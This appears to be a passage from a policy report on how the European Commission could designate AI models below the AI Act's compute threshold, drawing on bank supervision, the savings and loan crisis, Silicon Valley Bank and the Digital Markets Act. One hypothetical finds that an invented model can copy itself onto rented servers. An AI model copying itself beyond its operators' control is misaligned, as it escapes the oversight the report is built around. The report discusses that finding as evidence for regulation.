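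### The evidence on lobbying

The industry certainly lobbied. When the FSB withdrew its first proposals in 2014, *Asset managers cheer FSB retreat on Sifi plans*, a report in the trade publication Risk.net, called this a victory for investment firms that had "campaigned fiercely". Central Banking's *FSB holds fire on non-bank G-Sifi designation amid backlash* linked the 2015 decision to widespread criticism from the industry. FedFin, a financial policy consultancy, wrote that asset managers had got global regulators to abandon years of work.

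These accounts show that a campaign came before the retreat, but regulators could also have changed course because the campaign's arguments were good. FedFin itself thought the managers had started with an advantage because designation doesn't work. The regulators also didn't give in at first. Most respondents to the first consultation wanted the FSB and IOSCO to look only at funds. The two bodies accepted the suggestion to give more weight to leverage, but they also added a method for designating managers. They stopped four months later, after about 50 more comments, most of them on asset management. Without records of what FSB members said to each other, we can't separate pressure from persuasion. The lobbying doesn't affect how strong the case for regulating activities is.

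### A dangerous model or a dangerous practice

A useful test is how much danger would remain if the authority dealt only with the worst firm. For bond funds, nearly all would. The answer is less clear for Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund whose borrowing threatened the financial system in 1998. Its positions were unusually large, so supervising that one fund might have removed most of the danger. But US government auditors concluded that it could build those positions mainly because the banks and brokers it dealt with had failed to enforce their own risk standards. A rule for those lenders might have worked too, and it would also have covered later funds like it.

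The same test works for AI. Suppose most European banks use one general-purpose model, trained with far less compute than the threshold, to decide which payments to block as fraudulent. An error in the model, or an attack on it, could block wage and rent payments in several countries on the same day. A general rule would take a long time to write and would apply to only one company, because no other model is in this position. Designation fits better because it would put the Article 55 duties on that model's provider alone.

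Suppose that 30 small developers each release an open model that can help redesign viruses, without the safeguards that larger companies use. The models are mediocre at everything else, so the Commission might find it hard to show that any of them is equivalent to the most advanced models. Even if it succeeded with one, anyone could still download one of the other 29. A rule against releasing that capability without specified safeguards would cover all 30 and any that came later.

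The AI Act already contains rules of this kind. Its new prohibition on systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent applies however much compute went into the model. A rule about viruses would be harder to write, because lawmakers would have to define the capability, choose a test for it and avoid burdening ordinary biology software. It would also burden careful developers along with careless ones, which designation can avoid.

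### When "activities first" means neither

The case of asset managers is the strongest argument against starting with activities. The FSB postponed its work on firms until it had finished its recommendations on activities, and then did not resume it. The recommendations led to little change before the next crisis.

Some who asked for this order did not want the second half of it. SIFMA's asset management group welcomed the 2015 decision in a statement on Mondo Visione, but denied that managers or their funds pose systemic risk and asked the FSB to drop the method permanently. The National Law Review (2017) reports that the fund industry also strongly objected to the draft recommendations on activities. An industry is entitled to oppose both, but when it asks a regulator to regulate the activity instead, the regulator should check whether it would support any actual rule.

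"Neither" is slightly unfair to the FSB, because authorities adopted many of the requirements it recommended, even though funds stayed much the same. The FSB's clearest mistake was to set no deadline for returning to firms and no test of whether the rules on activities had worked. If it had set a deadline of, say, 2019, it would at least have had to say whether any dangerous firms remained.

The risk of ending up with neither tool is greater under the AI Act, because different bodies control them. The Commission can designate a model itself, but a new prohibition would need the agreement of the European Parliament and the member states. If the Commission waited for a general law on AI in banking before designating the payments model, it would be leaving a power it already has unused for the sake of a law it can only propose. It has a better reason to ask for a law in the virus example, though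 it could try to designate the most capable of the 30 models in the meantime.

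## Checking that similar cases get similar decisions

If the Commission designates one company's model, that company will ask why a rival's model was not designated. The Commission needs to answer that question before it decides, because afterwards its officials will be looking for arguments to defend the decision.

### Three ways to be arbitrary

Suppose the Commission designates Tarnholt-3, the invented model from earlier, but not another company's model with nearly the same test scores and number of users. Nobody could detect this inconsistency between cases by reading either decision alone.

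Or suppose the decision states that Tarnholt-3 can carry out serious cyberattacks, although the tests covered only ordinary software tasks. The tests do not support this claim. Repeating the mistake for every other model would make the decisions consistent, but it would not correct the mistake.

Officials might also choose the criteria after the target. For example, they might decide to designate Tarnholt-3, search its file for the most alarming fact, and then announce that the ability to work alone is decisive. For a different company, they might have chosen user numbers instead. Annex XIII makes this fairly easy because it doesn't assign weights to its criteria. Every statement in the decision could be true, so a court would struggle to notice the problem. The judge in the MetLife case could detect FSOC's change of approach only because FSOC had published guidance beforehand.

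### One bank, two examiners

Bank supervision offers the best evidence of how much trained officials differ when applying the same rules. Simply comparing strict and lenient supervisors would be misleading, because US banks can choose their supervisors by choosing a state or national charter, and risky banks may choose lenient ones.

Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2013), in *Inconsistent Regulators*, avoided this problem by using a 1994 law under which state and federal examiners take turns at many state-chartered banks. The examiners switch every 12 months, or every 18 for smaller banks, regardless of the bank's condition. The economists could therefore compare how the two kinds of examiner rated the same bank between 1996 and 2010.

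Each examination ends with a rating from 1 (few concerns) to 5 (extreme concerns), known as CAMELS after its six components: capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk. Only banks rated 1 or 2 take part in the rotation. Federal examiners made 62% of all downgrades and 69% of downgrades to 3 or worse. State examiners made 55% of upgrades. A switch from a state to a federal examiner worsened a bank's rating by about a third of the amount one bank's rating typically varies over time (the within-bank standard deviation). The gap was widest for management, where examiners have the most room for judgment.

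Under federal examiners, banks held more capital, reported more bad loans and earned less, but their lending grew no more slowly. Leniency was also associated with later trouble. A bank was 40% more likely to become severely distressed if the past gap between its federal and state ratings was one standard deviation larger. The economists are cautious about claiming that leniency caused the distress, because lenient examiners weren't assigned to states at random. They also note that the ideal number of troubled banks is above zero, because some risk-taking is useful. So the study is strong evidence that examiners differed, but weaker evidence that the state examiners were wrong.

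State examiners were more lenient where local unemployment was high and where their agencies had less money and expertise. The economists found no support for the idea that examiners were lenient in order to get jobs at banks.

### Disagreement within one authority

The Commission alone decides on AI designations, which avoids differences between agencies. But *Noisy Experts?* (Agarwal, Morais and colleagues, 2024), a study of 13,020 bank examinations, found that individual examiners differ more than agencies do. It estimates that a healthy bank that would otherwise be rated 2 has a 4.2% chance of an unsatisfactory rating at each examination because of who examines it. If that chance stayed the same over ten examinations by different people, the bank would have about a one in three chance of at least one such rating.

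Much of the disagreement is about weights. On average, management counts for about half of the overall rating, but examiners vary. Before Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, its examiners gave it a 3 for management and a 2 for everything else. An examiner who gave management a weight of 40% would get

0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × 2 = 2.4,

which rounds to a satisfactory 2. With a weight of 60%, the result is 2.6, which rounds to an unsatisfactory 3. The two examiners could agree on every fact about the bank and still disagree on whether it was sound. The bank's actual rating was 3, so in this case a heavy weight on a subjective component gave the better warning.

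Strictness also drifts over time. In *Bank Supervision as Information Production*, Beyhaghi, Chae and colleagues (2026) studied Federal Reserve ratings of bank holding companies from 2005 to 2023. Examiners were most lenient during the financial crisis and strictest in 2014, and had relaxed again before the bank failures of 2023. An authority could therefore be consistent across this year's cases but inconsistent with its decisions of three years ago.

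The European Central Bank starts with an automatic score for each bank, the plain average of four element scores. Supervisors may then improve it by one notch or worsen it by two. Bobeică and Oprică found in *The role of judgement in supervisory scores* that judgment contributed almost as much to changes in the final scores as the automatic score did. Claudia Buch, who chairs the ECB's supervisory board, cited their early results in *Comments on the paper* (2025) as evidence that this discretion reflects shared priorities. The published paper attributes some of it to shared priorities, but the larger part to factors specific to each bank. Those factors could reflect real knowledge of the bank or the habits of its supervisors, and the scores alone aren't enough to tell which. To catch unjustified differences, a directorate separate from day-to-day supervision compares each proposed result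 with those of similar banks.

Experts on AI risk probably disagree more than bank examiners, who find out fairly often which banks got into trouble. In a forecasting tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, the AI specialists' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3%. The median among superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting world events, was 0.38%, and months of discussion brought the two groups little closer. Designation does not require such a forecast. The scientific panel can look at test results and user numbers, on which agreement should be easier. But people who differ eightfold about the overall danger will probably also differ about how alarming a test result is, and a close vote could depend on who sits on the panel.

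### How the Commission designated the iPad's operating system

The closest EU precedent for designation below a threshold comes from the Digital Markets Act, which puts extra duties on "gatekeepers", the large platforms through which businesses reach their customers. The European Commission's *Case DMA.100047* (2023), which opened the investigation into Apple's iPadOS, sets out the legal basis. Under Article 3(1), a company is a gatekeeper if it has a significant impact on the internal market, provides an important gateway between business users and end users, and has an entrenched and durable position or will foreseeably have one. Under Article 3(2), a company above certain thresholds is presumed to meet these three conditions. Article 3(8) requires the Commission to designate a company that misses a threshold if a market investigation under Article 17 finds that it meets the conditions.

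Apple told the Commission in July 2023 that iPadOS fell short of the threshold of 45 million monthly end users in the EU, although it had more than enough business users. The Commission opened its investigation on 5 September, the same day it designated Apple for the iPhone's operating system, the App Store and the Safari browser. The Commission sent Apple preliminary findings on 13 December and gave it access to the file, according to the official summary, *Streszczenie decyzji Komisji z dnia 29 kwietnia 2024 r* (2024). Apple replied on 17 January 2024, and the Commission designated iPadOS on 29 April. The investigation took just under eight months, against a target of 12.

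iPadOS had eleven times the threshold number of business users, according to iClarified's *EU Says Apple iPadOS Must Comply With Digital Markets Act* (2024). The Commission also found that iPad owners were unusually willing to pay, which made them valuable to app developers, and that both groups would find it hard to leave. iPadOS had been one of the two leading tablet operating systems in the EU for more than ten years, and the Commission expected its user numbers to keep growing.

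Lawmakers listed the relevant factors in 2022, so the criteria mostly predate the models they might be used to designate. But the Commission may consider "some or all" of the criteria, so it could still pick the ones that suited a particular case.

A later decision allows a rough test of consistency. In February 2026, the European Commission (2026) declined to designate Apple Maps and Apple Ads, although Apple had notified it that both reached the thresholds. It found that Maps had relatively low use in the EU and Ads had very limited scale. Several of the Commission's reasons for opening the iPadOS case concerned Apple's linked products and corporate structure. Those reasons also apply to Maps and Ads, so they can't explain the different outcomes, but the strong position of iPadOS among tablets can. Based on the published reasons, the decisions look consistent, because each depended on whether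 the service was an important gateway.

*Apple agrees to open iPadOS to third-party app stores in EU* cites unnamed sources as saying that Apple would not fight the iPadOS designation. Apple had six months to comply. At the end of that period, the European Commission's *Apple’s operating system iPadOS must comply with all relevant obligations* (2024) listed what Apple had to allow, including other app stores, a default browser of the user's choice, and effective access to iPadOS features for accessories such as headphones.

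The iPad was an easier case than most AI models below the compute threshold will be. Apple far exceeded the financial and business-user thresholds, so the Commission mainly had to justify designation despite a shortfall in end users. User numbers are also better evidence of a service's role as a gateway than compute is of a model's capability.

### A procedure for AI models

The Commission could check for all three faults in six steps. The delays are rough estimates for one model, assuming that testing is complete.

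| Step | Fault it mainly catches | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Fix the criteria, their weights and the rules for choosing comparison models | Criteria chosen after the target | None, if done once a year for all cases |
| Have two teams score the model and similar ones with the names removed | Inconsistency between cases | 2 weeks |
| Compare the result with models left undesignated | Inconsistency between cases | 3 working days |
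| Ask anyone who disagrees to write down why | Reasons that do not match the evidence | 2 working days |
| Hear the provider on a draft decision | Reasons that do not match the evidence | 2 to 5 weeks |
| Publish the reasons, with secrets removed | All three, but too late for this case | None before the decision |

Together, these steps take five to eight weeks. If an open release were three weeks away, the Commission could cut the scoring to three days, limit the comparison and the dissent to two days combined, and give the provider the normal minimum of ten working days. The comparison is worth keeping even then, because it takes little work and only the Commission has the files to do it.

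Having two teams score the same file shows how much the result depends on who does the scoring. In one of the earlier calculations, Tarnholt-3 scored 0.63 against a cut-off of 0.6. If two teams typically differ by 0.1 on the same file, a margin of 0.03 means very little, and the Commission should either run more tests or admit that the case is close. Officials will sometimes recognise a well-known model from its results, but even imperfect blinding should make it harder for them to favour a company without noticing.

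The comparison with undesignated models works only if the Commission keeps a short record each time it decides not to act. Even then, the records will cover only models that somebody thought worth examining. The Commission could borrow from the bank rotation by picking a few models at random each year, including some that nobody has complained about, and sending them to a second team. The AI Office's evaluation unit is small, so this may mean three or four models a year.

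Writing a dissent takes little time, but it is awkward for the Commission because a provider's lawyers will quote it in court. Officials may therefore prefer to keep their doubts to themselves. The Commission could publish the substance of a dissent without naming the official who wrote it, along with its answer.

A provider is good at spotting errors about its own model, but it can't see its competitors' confidential files, so a hearing will rarely reveal that similar models were treated differently. Published reasons make such inconsistencies easier to spot, even if confidential figures are given only as ranges. For example, the public version of the iPadOS opening decision gives the number of end users as "[less than 45] million", which protects Apple's exact figure but shows that it was below the threshold. The Commission could publish a model's compute in the same way.

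### Does this turn judgment back into a rule?

One objection to making officials fix criteria and weights in advance is that they will miss cases nobody foresaw, and handling such cases is the main reason to give them discretion. The bank studies partly support this objection. Beyhaghi and colleagues could predict 70–80% of the variation in ratings from past ratings, accounts and market data. Examiners' ratings differed more from the predictions when the examiners visited the bank in person or worked nearby, so some of the differences probably reflected what they had learned there. Agarwal, Morais and colleagues found that examiners' ratings predicted trouble better than a simple formula did.

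But they also found that the examiners who departed furthest from the formula predicted no better than their colleagues. A fixed reweighting of the examiners' component ratings predicted changes in loan performance better than the overall ratings they gave. In the revised version of the paper, *Weighted Noise*, machine-learning models beat the examiners at narrow forecasting tasks, though they did not reproduce the examiners' assessments. This favours moderate limits on judgment rather than abolishing it, especially for AI models, where there are far fewer past cases from which to work out a formula.

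The Commission can also allow new reasons for designation while guarding against reasons invented for a single company. Suppose testers find that Tarnholt-3 can copy itself onto rented servers, which the annual criteria do not mention. The Commission could treat this as evidence of autonomy under Annex XIII, write down why it matters and what result would count as dangerous, and only then run the same test on the comparison models. If two undesignated models can also do it, the Commission must look into them or explain the difference. If only Tarnholt-3 can, there is a good reason for the new criterion to affect only one company. The extra tests might take two weeks, and the Commission should add the criterion to next year's list.

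This would still miss some cases. An experienced tester may feel that a model is dangerous without being able to say what result would prove it. US bankers and regulators have a similar argument about management ratings. According to American Banker's *Examiner discretion takes center stage in CAMELS debate*, critics expect bad management to show up in measurable ways elsewhere, while defenders reply that by the time it does, it can be too late. For AI, the tester's hunch should be enough to start an investigation, which places a fairly small burden on the provider, but not to designate the model. The provider could not contest a hunch, and nobody could check whether the tester would have felt the same about another company's model.

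## Recognising and preventing failure to act

An authority that never designates any company treats them all alike, so consistency checks will not reveal that it is neglecting its power. Supervisors call it forbearance when they choose not to use a power despite having grounds to. Forbearance is sometimes wise, but officials who gain little by acting can also be expected to choose it.

### Why officials have reasons to wait

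In the starting case for the decision rule, designating a model costs €25 million and prevents €40 million of harm on average. Suppose the officials who decide get credit for only 30% of the harm they prevent but are blamed for the whole cost. They weigh a benefit of €12 million against a cost of €25 million and decide not to designate the model. Designation would look worthwhile to them only if they got credit for at least 62.5% of the harm prevented.

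The 30% is invented, but some simple arithmetic shows why the credit would be low. The model in that case has a 2% chance of causing serious harm. Suppose the Commission designated 1,000 models like it, and designation prevented one in five of the disasters they would otherwise cause. Of these models, 980 would never have caused a disaster, and their providers could point this out. Another 16 would cause one despite the extra duties, and people would blame the Commission. Designation would avert only four disasters, and nobody could say which four models would have caused them.

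Some regulators have the opposite bias, towards intervening too much. Critics often say drug regulators are too cautious because patients harmed by an approved drug are easier to identify than patients who died waiting for one. Officials tend to avoid whichever mistake has visible victims. With designation, the visible victim is the provider, at least until a disaster happens. After that, officials may well designate too many models.

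The economists Arnoud Boot and Anjan Thakor describe another motive in *Self-Interested Bank Regulation* (1993). In their model, the public doesn't know how good a regulator is at monitoring banks and takes a bank closure as a sign of poor monitoring. A regulator that cares about its reputation therefore closes banks later than is best for society.

Suppose the public thinks a regulator is equally likely to be good or poor, and that one bank in ten gets into trouble under a good regulator but three in ten under a poor one. When the regulator closes a bank, the public lowers its estimate of the chance that the regulator is good from 50% to 25%. If half of all troubled banks recover when left alone, waiting gives the regulator an even chance that the public never learns the bank was in trouble.

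This motive is probably weak the first time the AI Office considers a model, since nobody expected the office to stop the company from training it. It is stronger the second time, because if the office closed an alert about a model in March, designating it in September would suggest that the March decision was wrong.

### The cost of delay in the savings and loan crisis

US savings and loan institutions, or thrifts, funded long-term, fixed-rate mortgages with short-term deposits. When interest rates rose sharply after 1979, many thrifts had to pay depositors more than their old mortgages earned. By 1982, their unrecorded losses exceeded the resources of the federal fund that insured their deposits.

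Regulators left most of these thrifts open. They lowered the capital requirement from about 5% of assets to 3% and adopted accounting rules that made thrifts look healthier than they were. They knew many thrifts were insolvent. GAO's *Thrift Industry* (1986), a report by Congress's auditors, found that the number of insolvent thrifts had grown steadily from 1982 to 1985. GAO's *Thrift Industry* (1987) counted 445 thrifts that had received forbearance.

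The economist Edward Kane blamed the incentives of regulators, who were supposed to protect taxpayers but also had to satisfy politicians and the industry, and had careers to think about. Kane and Yu's *How Much Did Capital Forbearance Add to the Cost* argues that leaving the losses off the insurance fund's books "protected the reputations and careers of top officials". Regulators also had less selfish reasons to wait, since interest rates might fall again and the fund couldn't afford to close so many thrifts. All of these explanations predict delay, so the delay alone doesn't show how much self-interest mattered.

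The cost of failing to act is easier to estimate. *Capital Forbearance and Thrifts* (DeGennaro and Thomson, 1992) identified the 996 thrifts that failed to meet capital standards at the end of 1979. It excluded 44 that closed or merged during 1980 and followed the other 952 until July 1992. By then, 561 had failed, had merged into a thrift that later failed, or were under government control.

They estimated that dealing with all 952 thrifts in 1980 would have cost $8.4 billion. The 361 that eventually closed as independent institutions cost $49.7 billion, or $20.3 billion discounted to 1980, more than twice the estimated cost of prompt action on the whole group. The 1980 estimate depends on assumptions about how long the thrifts' loans and deposits had left to run. Under the most pessimistic assumptions, the losses already on the thrifts' books were $13.8 billion, well below $20.3 billion.

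The regulators were right that interest rates would fall, and short-term rates were back in single digits by August 1982, but taxpayers still lost money. The estimate also leaves out the damage to other institutions. Insolvent thrifts offered high rates to attract deposits, which forced healthy competitors to pay more too.

### What a study of failures leaves out

An earlier analysis for the Congressional Budget Office examined 1,130 thrifts that had failed or were about to. It estimated that closing them as soon as they became insolvent could have saved up to $66 billion. DeGennaro and Thomson point out that the analysis omits thrifts that became insolvent and then recovered, so it may exaggerate the benefit of acting early.

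This error can reverse a study's conclusion. Suppose 100 banks are in trouble and closing one early costs $10 million. If regulators wait, 70 recover at no cost and 30 fail at a cost of $25 million each. A researcher who studies only the 30 failures finds that they cost $750 million, when closing them early would have cost $300 million, and concludes that waiting wasted $450 million. But the regulators couldn't know which 30 would fail. Closing all 100 would have cost $1 billion, so waiting saved $250 million.

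DeGennaro and Thomson largely avoid this problem because they chose their thrifts by their condition in 1979, before anyone knew which would survive. Their study and the Budget Office's are both biased in the other direction. The government paid when a thrift failed but got no share of the profits when one recovered. It would have received a share if it had taken the thrift over and sold it later. Still, this was one crisis in one industry, and an authority facing a different danger might fare better.

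The timing of interventions can also be evidence of failure to act. In *The Politics of Bank Failures* (2005), Craig Brown and Serdar Dinç studied large private banks in 21 emerging economies during the 1990s, about a quarter of which failed within seven years. Governments were much less likely to take over a failing bank or cancel its licence before an election than after one, even after accounting for the state of the economy, the state of the bank and other factors. Banks don't normally get into trouble according to the electoral calendar, so the pattern is good evidence that governments delayed for political reasons. It doesn't show what the delays cost, and the Commission doesn't face voters in the same way.

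### Silicon Valley Bank

Supervisors can also be slow to act on problems they have already documented. Silicon Valley Bank had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed in March 2023, about three times as many as its peers, according to *Key Takeaways From Regulatory Review of Bank Failures*. The Federal Reserve (2023) concluded in its own review that supervisors had not fully appreciated how vulnerable the bank was and had not done enough about the weaknesses they did identify.

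| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| February 2021 | The bank moved into the Federal Reserve's group for large banks after passing $100 billion in assets |
| May 2021 | The previous supervisory team rated it satisfactory overall |
| October–November 2021 | The new team considered rating its governance deficient, but officials decided there was not yet enough support |
| August 2022 | Supervisors issued the lower rating, which normally leads to an enforcement agreement |
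| December 2022 | The team told senior officials that clients had withdrawn a net $49 billion that year |
| 10 March 2023 | The bank failed while the enforcement agreement was still a draft |

Staff told the Federal Reserve's reviewers that they had felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to collect more evidence before criticising one, though no written policy required this. They were also reluctant to overturn a rating that colleagues had given only months before, which is close to the behaviour that Boot and Thakor's model predicts. In 2021, supervisors told the bank to expect a separate agreement about its computer systems, but dropped the plan because they thought policymakers would not pursue it.

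In *The Fed's Report on the Failure of Silicon Valley Bank*, the banking commentator bankregblog called these conclusions about culture the most interesting in the review but also the "most nebulous". They rest partly on interviews held after the failure, when staff had reason to blame their leaders, though the dates in the table don't depend on anyone's memory. Michael Barr, who led the review, was also judging a policy his predecessor had introduced.

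The stricter rules for large banks seem to have made supervisors more cautious about banks just below the line. As Silicon Valley Bank grew towards $100 billion, supervisors did not watch it more closely, partly because policymakers worried that they would impose the stricter rules early. The same could happen under the AI Act. An official who wants to designate a model trained with 8 × 10^24 operations will face the objection that the company planned around the 10^25 threshold. The Act expressly allows designation below the threshold, so the official has a better answer than the bank's supervisors had, but may still prefer to avoid the argument.

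It is less certain that faster action would have saved the bank. Supervisors had rated its liquidity strong until 2021 and did not fully appreciate the danger of relying on depositors who were so alike. An agreement about governance might not have stopped those depositors from withdrawing their money. The case is also well known only because the bank failed. Supervisors may have been just as slow with banks that survived, and a review of this one failure can't show how often that happened.

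The Federal Reserve's internal checks did not catch the problem. In 2022, Board staff rated the San Francisco Reserve Bank's supervision of large banks "strong". Some of the staff who worked on these evaluations had also taken part in the supervision. If the AI Office reviewed its own decisions, the review could have the same weakness.

### Forcing a response

In response to the thrift crisis, Congress passed a law in 1991 that requires regulators to act when a bank's capital falls below set levels. This system, called prompt corrective action, uses several measures of capital, the simplest of which compares capital with total assets.

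| Capital as a share of assets | Required response |
|---|---|
| Below 4% | The bank must submit a plan to restore its capital, and the law limits its growth |
| Below 3% | The regulator must take further measures, such as making the bank raise capital |
| 2% or less | The regulator must generally close the bank or take control of it within 90 days, or document why another course would be better |

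The most basic safeguard against failure to act is to require a regulator to justify waiting. Under most discretionary powers, including designation under the AI Act, the authority has to justify acting but can wait without giving a reason.

The system did not keep the cost of bank failures low in the 2008 crisis. A 2011 Government Accountability Office review found that every bank that had gone through the process for low capital since 2008 and then failed had caused a loss to the insurance fund. Relative to the banks' assets, these losses were about as large as those at failed banks that had not gone through it. The comparison leaves out banks that survived, some of which may have raised capital because they feared the process.

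One reason for the disappointing result is that capital is a late warning. It falls only when a bank records its losses, and managers have an incentive to delay recording them. At Silicon Valley Bank, supervisors still rated capital satisfactory in October 2022, although the bank's bonds had lost a great deal of value. Regulators may also loosen a capital standard when banks fail to meet it. When too many thrifts failed to meet an earlier standard, regulators lowered it and changed how thrifts measured capital.

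An AI version would need an earlier signal that officials can't easily redefine. For instance, the Commission could announce that it will open a case whenever a model below the compute threshold scores as high as the median systemic-risk model on a published hacking test run by an independent laboratory. The Commission would then have 90 days to propose designating the model or explain why not.

This would force the Commission to consider the model but would not decide the outcome in advance. To stop providers from training models specifically for the test, the Commission should use several tests and keep some questions secret. It should change the tests only on a fixed date each year, after asking the scientific panel. Otherwise, officials who dislike the results could look for an easier test.

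### Deadlines, records and outside triggers

A deadline would have helped at Silicon Valley Bank, where the lower rating created a presumption of enforcement but the agreement was still unfinished almost seven months later. But officials can meet a deadline with a token step, as the AI Office could by answering an alert with a request for documents. A tight deadline could even lead to more inaction, because closing a case takes less work than designating a model. A deadline would work better if officials had to give reasons for either choice, and if overdue cases went automatically to the AI Board, which represents the member states.

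A duty to record decisions not to act makes somebody answerable for them. If a model later causes a disaster, investigators can see who decided not to designate it, what they knew and why they waited. Officials therefore give more weight to preventable harm, though perhaps not by as much as a rise from 30% to 62.5%. But some will designate a harmless model to avoid having their name on a refusal. A written reason that looked sensible when the official gave it should therefore protect that official even if it turns out to be wrong.

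Officials can avoid the duty by never opening a case. FSOC's designations committee, for example, had no decisions to record because it never held its scheduled meetings. The duty should therefore begin with an event officials don't control, such as an alert from the panel or a serious incident.

In August 2026, the AI Office opened separate channels for public complaints, whistleblowers and companies that build on general-purpose models, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), a report for the Chinese news outlet Yicai. But a complaint must concern a suspected breach of the rules, and the provider of an undesignated model below the threshold has no Article 55 duties to breach. A complaint about such a model might still alert officials to a danger, but a duty to answer complaints would not clearly oblige them to consider designation, so the panel's alerts fit this purpose better.

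US banking law also requires a review after the harm if a failed bank causes a large enough loss to the deposit insurance fund. An inspector general must then examine how the bank's regulator supervised it. One such review, the Federal Reserve OIG's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023), recommended guidance requiring supervisors of large banks to assess forward-looking risks as well as financial indicators. The review came too late for that bank, but supervisors of other banks know that someone outside their team will read their files after a comparable loss. The EU could require a similar review whenever a model that the AI Office examined but did not designate causes a serious incident.

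### When waiting is right

Closing every insolvent thrift in 1982 would have eliminated some that later recovered. DeGennaro and Thomson cite a federal audit of 222 thrifts that were insolvent that December. By September 1986, 65 were solvent again, 80 were still insolvent, and the other 77 had merged, closed or needed government help. The 65 recoveries are an argument for patience, though only 25 of those thrifts had capital above 3% of assets.

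Acting early against an AI model can also do harm. A provider might withdraw its model from the EU, leaving hospitals or small companies that rely on it without a replacement. A court might overturn a weak decision, which could make officials more timid next time. Sometimes the provider can fix the problem faster than the Commission can designate the model. For example, if a company agrees to postpone an open release for two months while outside experts test its model, designation might add little during those months.

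How long the Commission should wait depends partly on what it expects to learn. In the earlier example of testing before deciding, immediate designation brought an expected net gain of €15 million, and testing first raised this to €22.5 million if it caused no delay. Now suppose the benefits and costs of designation both build up evenly over a year. If testing takes *m* months, the expected gain is

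€22.5 million × (12 − m) ÷ 12,

which falls to €15 million when m = 4. A three-month test is therefore worth waiting for, but a six-month test isn't. If the provider plans an open release next month, even the three-month test is too slow, because most of the benefit would be gone before the results arrived.

When the Commission decides to wait, it should set an end date and write down what it expects to learn by then. The thrift regulators waited for interest rates to fall, but many insolvent thrifts stayed open after rates fell. The Commission should also ask the provider for something in return for waiting, such as access for testers or a delayed release.

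### Signs to watch for at the AI Office

Unanswered alerts would be a clear sign that the AI Office was failing to act, but no alert is publicly known. The Office's requests for information are more revealing, because they should eventually lead to further action or to an explanation of why none is needed.

Politicians began to complain almost as soon as the AI Office could enforce the rules. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, objected that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a company blog post, 高 reports. He urged the office to use its powers more actively. Axel Voss, another member of the Parliament, said enforcement was "not on the level" he wanted, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026). In November, three AI policy organisations, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, wrote an open letter asking EU leaders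 to go beyond information requests. Uuk writes that they want the Commission to use its full range of measures, including evaluating models, fining companies and removing models from the market.

The Commission has replied mostly by describing what it could do. On 11 September, its spokesman Thomas Regnier said it was "high time" for providers to get their models under control, and that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall a model in extreme cases (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026). In October, Henna Virkkunen said the EU was "well equipped" to deal with the safety of very capable models (The News International, *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?*, 2026). *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) quotes her as ready to take "all necessary steps". These statements don't commit the Commission to a particular step or date.

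It would be unfair to call this forbearance yet. By early December, the Commission had held its enforcement powers for only four months, had sent OpenAI and Anthropic a second round of questions and, according to Stanciuc, was preparing formal investigations. If by the summer of 2027 it has neither opened an investigation nor given a public explanation, the comparison with Silicon Valley Bank will be much harder to avoid.

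Staffing is the most measurable sign, although the published figures count different groups. Stan reported 36 people in the evaluation unit in July 2026. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* reports that Virkkunen told the Parliament the whole AI Office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds. More recently, Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* reported a combined 71 people in the unit for advanced models and the unit for regulation and compliance, with about 40 more posts expected during 2027.

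If the Commission fills all of those posts and nobody leaves, the two units will have about 111 people. Pour Demain wants at least 160 for the supervision of general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare. Recruitment may be slow. Transformer's earlier article *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported that the office had more than 125 staff and planned to hire another 35 by the end of that year. Virkkunen's later figure of more than 140 suggests that the office missed its hiring target or that other staff left.

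The first requests went to more than 30 companies, which leaves the two units with slightly more than two people per company. The Federal Reserve had 15 people working full-time on Silicon Valley Bank alone at the end of 2022, after asking for 20. That team still didn't act in time, so extra staff don't guarantee timely action. But a staff shortage gives officials another reason not to look for dangerous models below the threshold, since each one they find adds to their work. Thrift regulators similarly had little reason to identify insolvent thrifts that they lacked the money to close.

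Outsiders can't currently tell whether the Commission has examined models below the threshold and found them harmless, or hasn't examined them. The Commission could make this clearer by publishing how many such models it examines each year and how many of those cases it closes.

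## Protecting the decision from political and trade pressure

Even with enough staff and a complete file, the AI Office cannot designate a model by itself. That power belongs to the Commission, which also negotiates the EU's trade agreements and promotes European industry. Most of the leading models come from American companies, so the commissioners could have to decide on a designation during tariff talks with Washington.

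### Where pressure can enter

The Commission created the AI Office in 2024 inside its department for digital policy, so the office is not a separate legal entity. Besides supervising models, it helps European companies develop and adopt AI. Uuk writes that the office reported on both its enforcement and its innovation work to the AI Act's Advisory Forum on 16 November 2026.

The 27 commissioners decide collectively whether to designate a model, unless they delegate that power. The EU treaties forbid them to take instructions from any government, including those of France and the United States. But the trade commissioner can still tell colleagues that a designation would come at a bad time, which is arguably part of the job.

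The scientific panel is probably the hardest body to pressure, because its members work outside the Commission and 31 of them must support an alert. The AI Office is easier to pressure. Table.Media's *Digital Regulation* (2026) reported in April that Brussels regarded its digital rules as non-negotiable but planned to involve the US government in implementing them. Once officials have drafted a designation, other departments, including the trade department, can normally comment on it. The Commission's president then decides when the designation goes on the commissioners' agenda.

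In *We are ready to discuss digital rules with the US* (Corlin and Tadeo, 2026), the trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, described the EU's position by saying, "We cannot give anything that concerns our legislation, but we are ready to talk." This position protects the compute threshold fairly well, because the Commission could only change it openly. It gives much less protection to designation below the threshold, because the Commission could satisfy a trading partner by not designating a model, without changing the law.

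### Threats and lobbying since 2025

In July 2025, the EU and the US agreed on a 15% US tariff on most EU goods. They soon disagreed about what they had promised on digital rules. According to Euronews (2025), the joint statement mentioned "unjustified digital trade barriers" only in connection with network fees and electronic transmissions. But the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said in December that the deal included language on non-discrimination and fair treatment for US digital companies (Bloomberg Government, *Greer ‘Disappointed’ in EU Treatment of US Tech After Trade Deal*, 2025).

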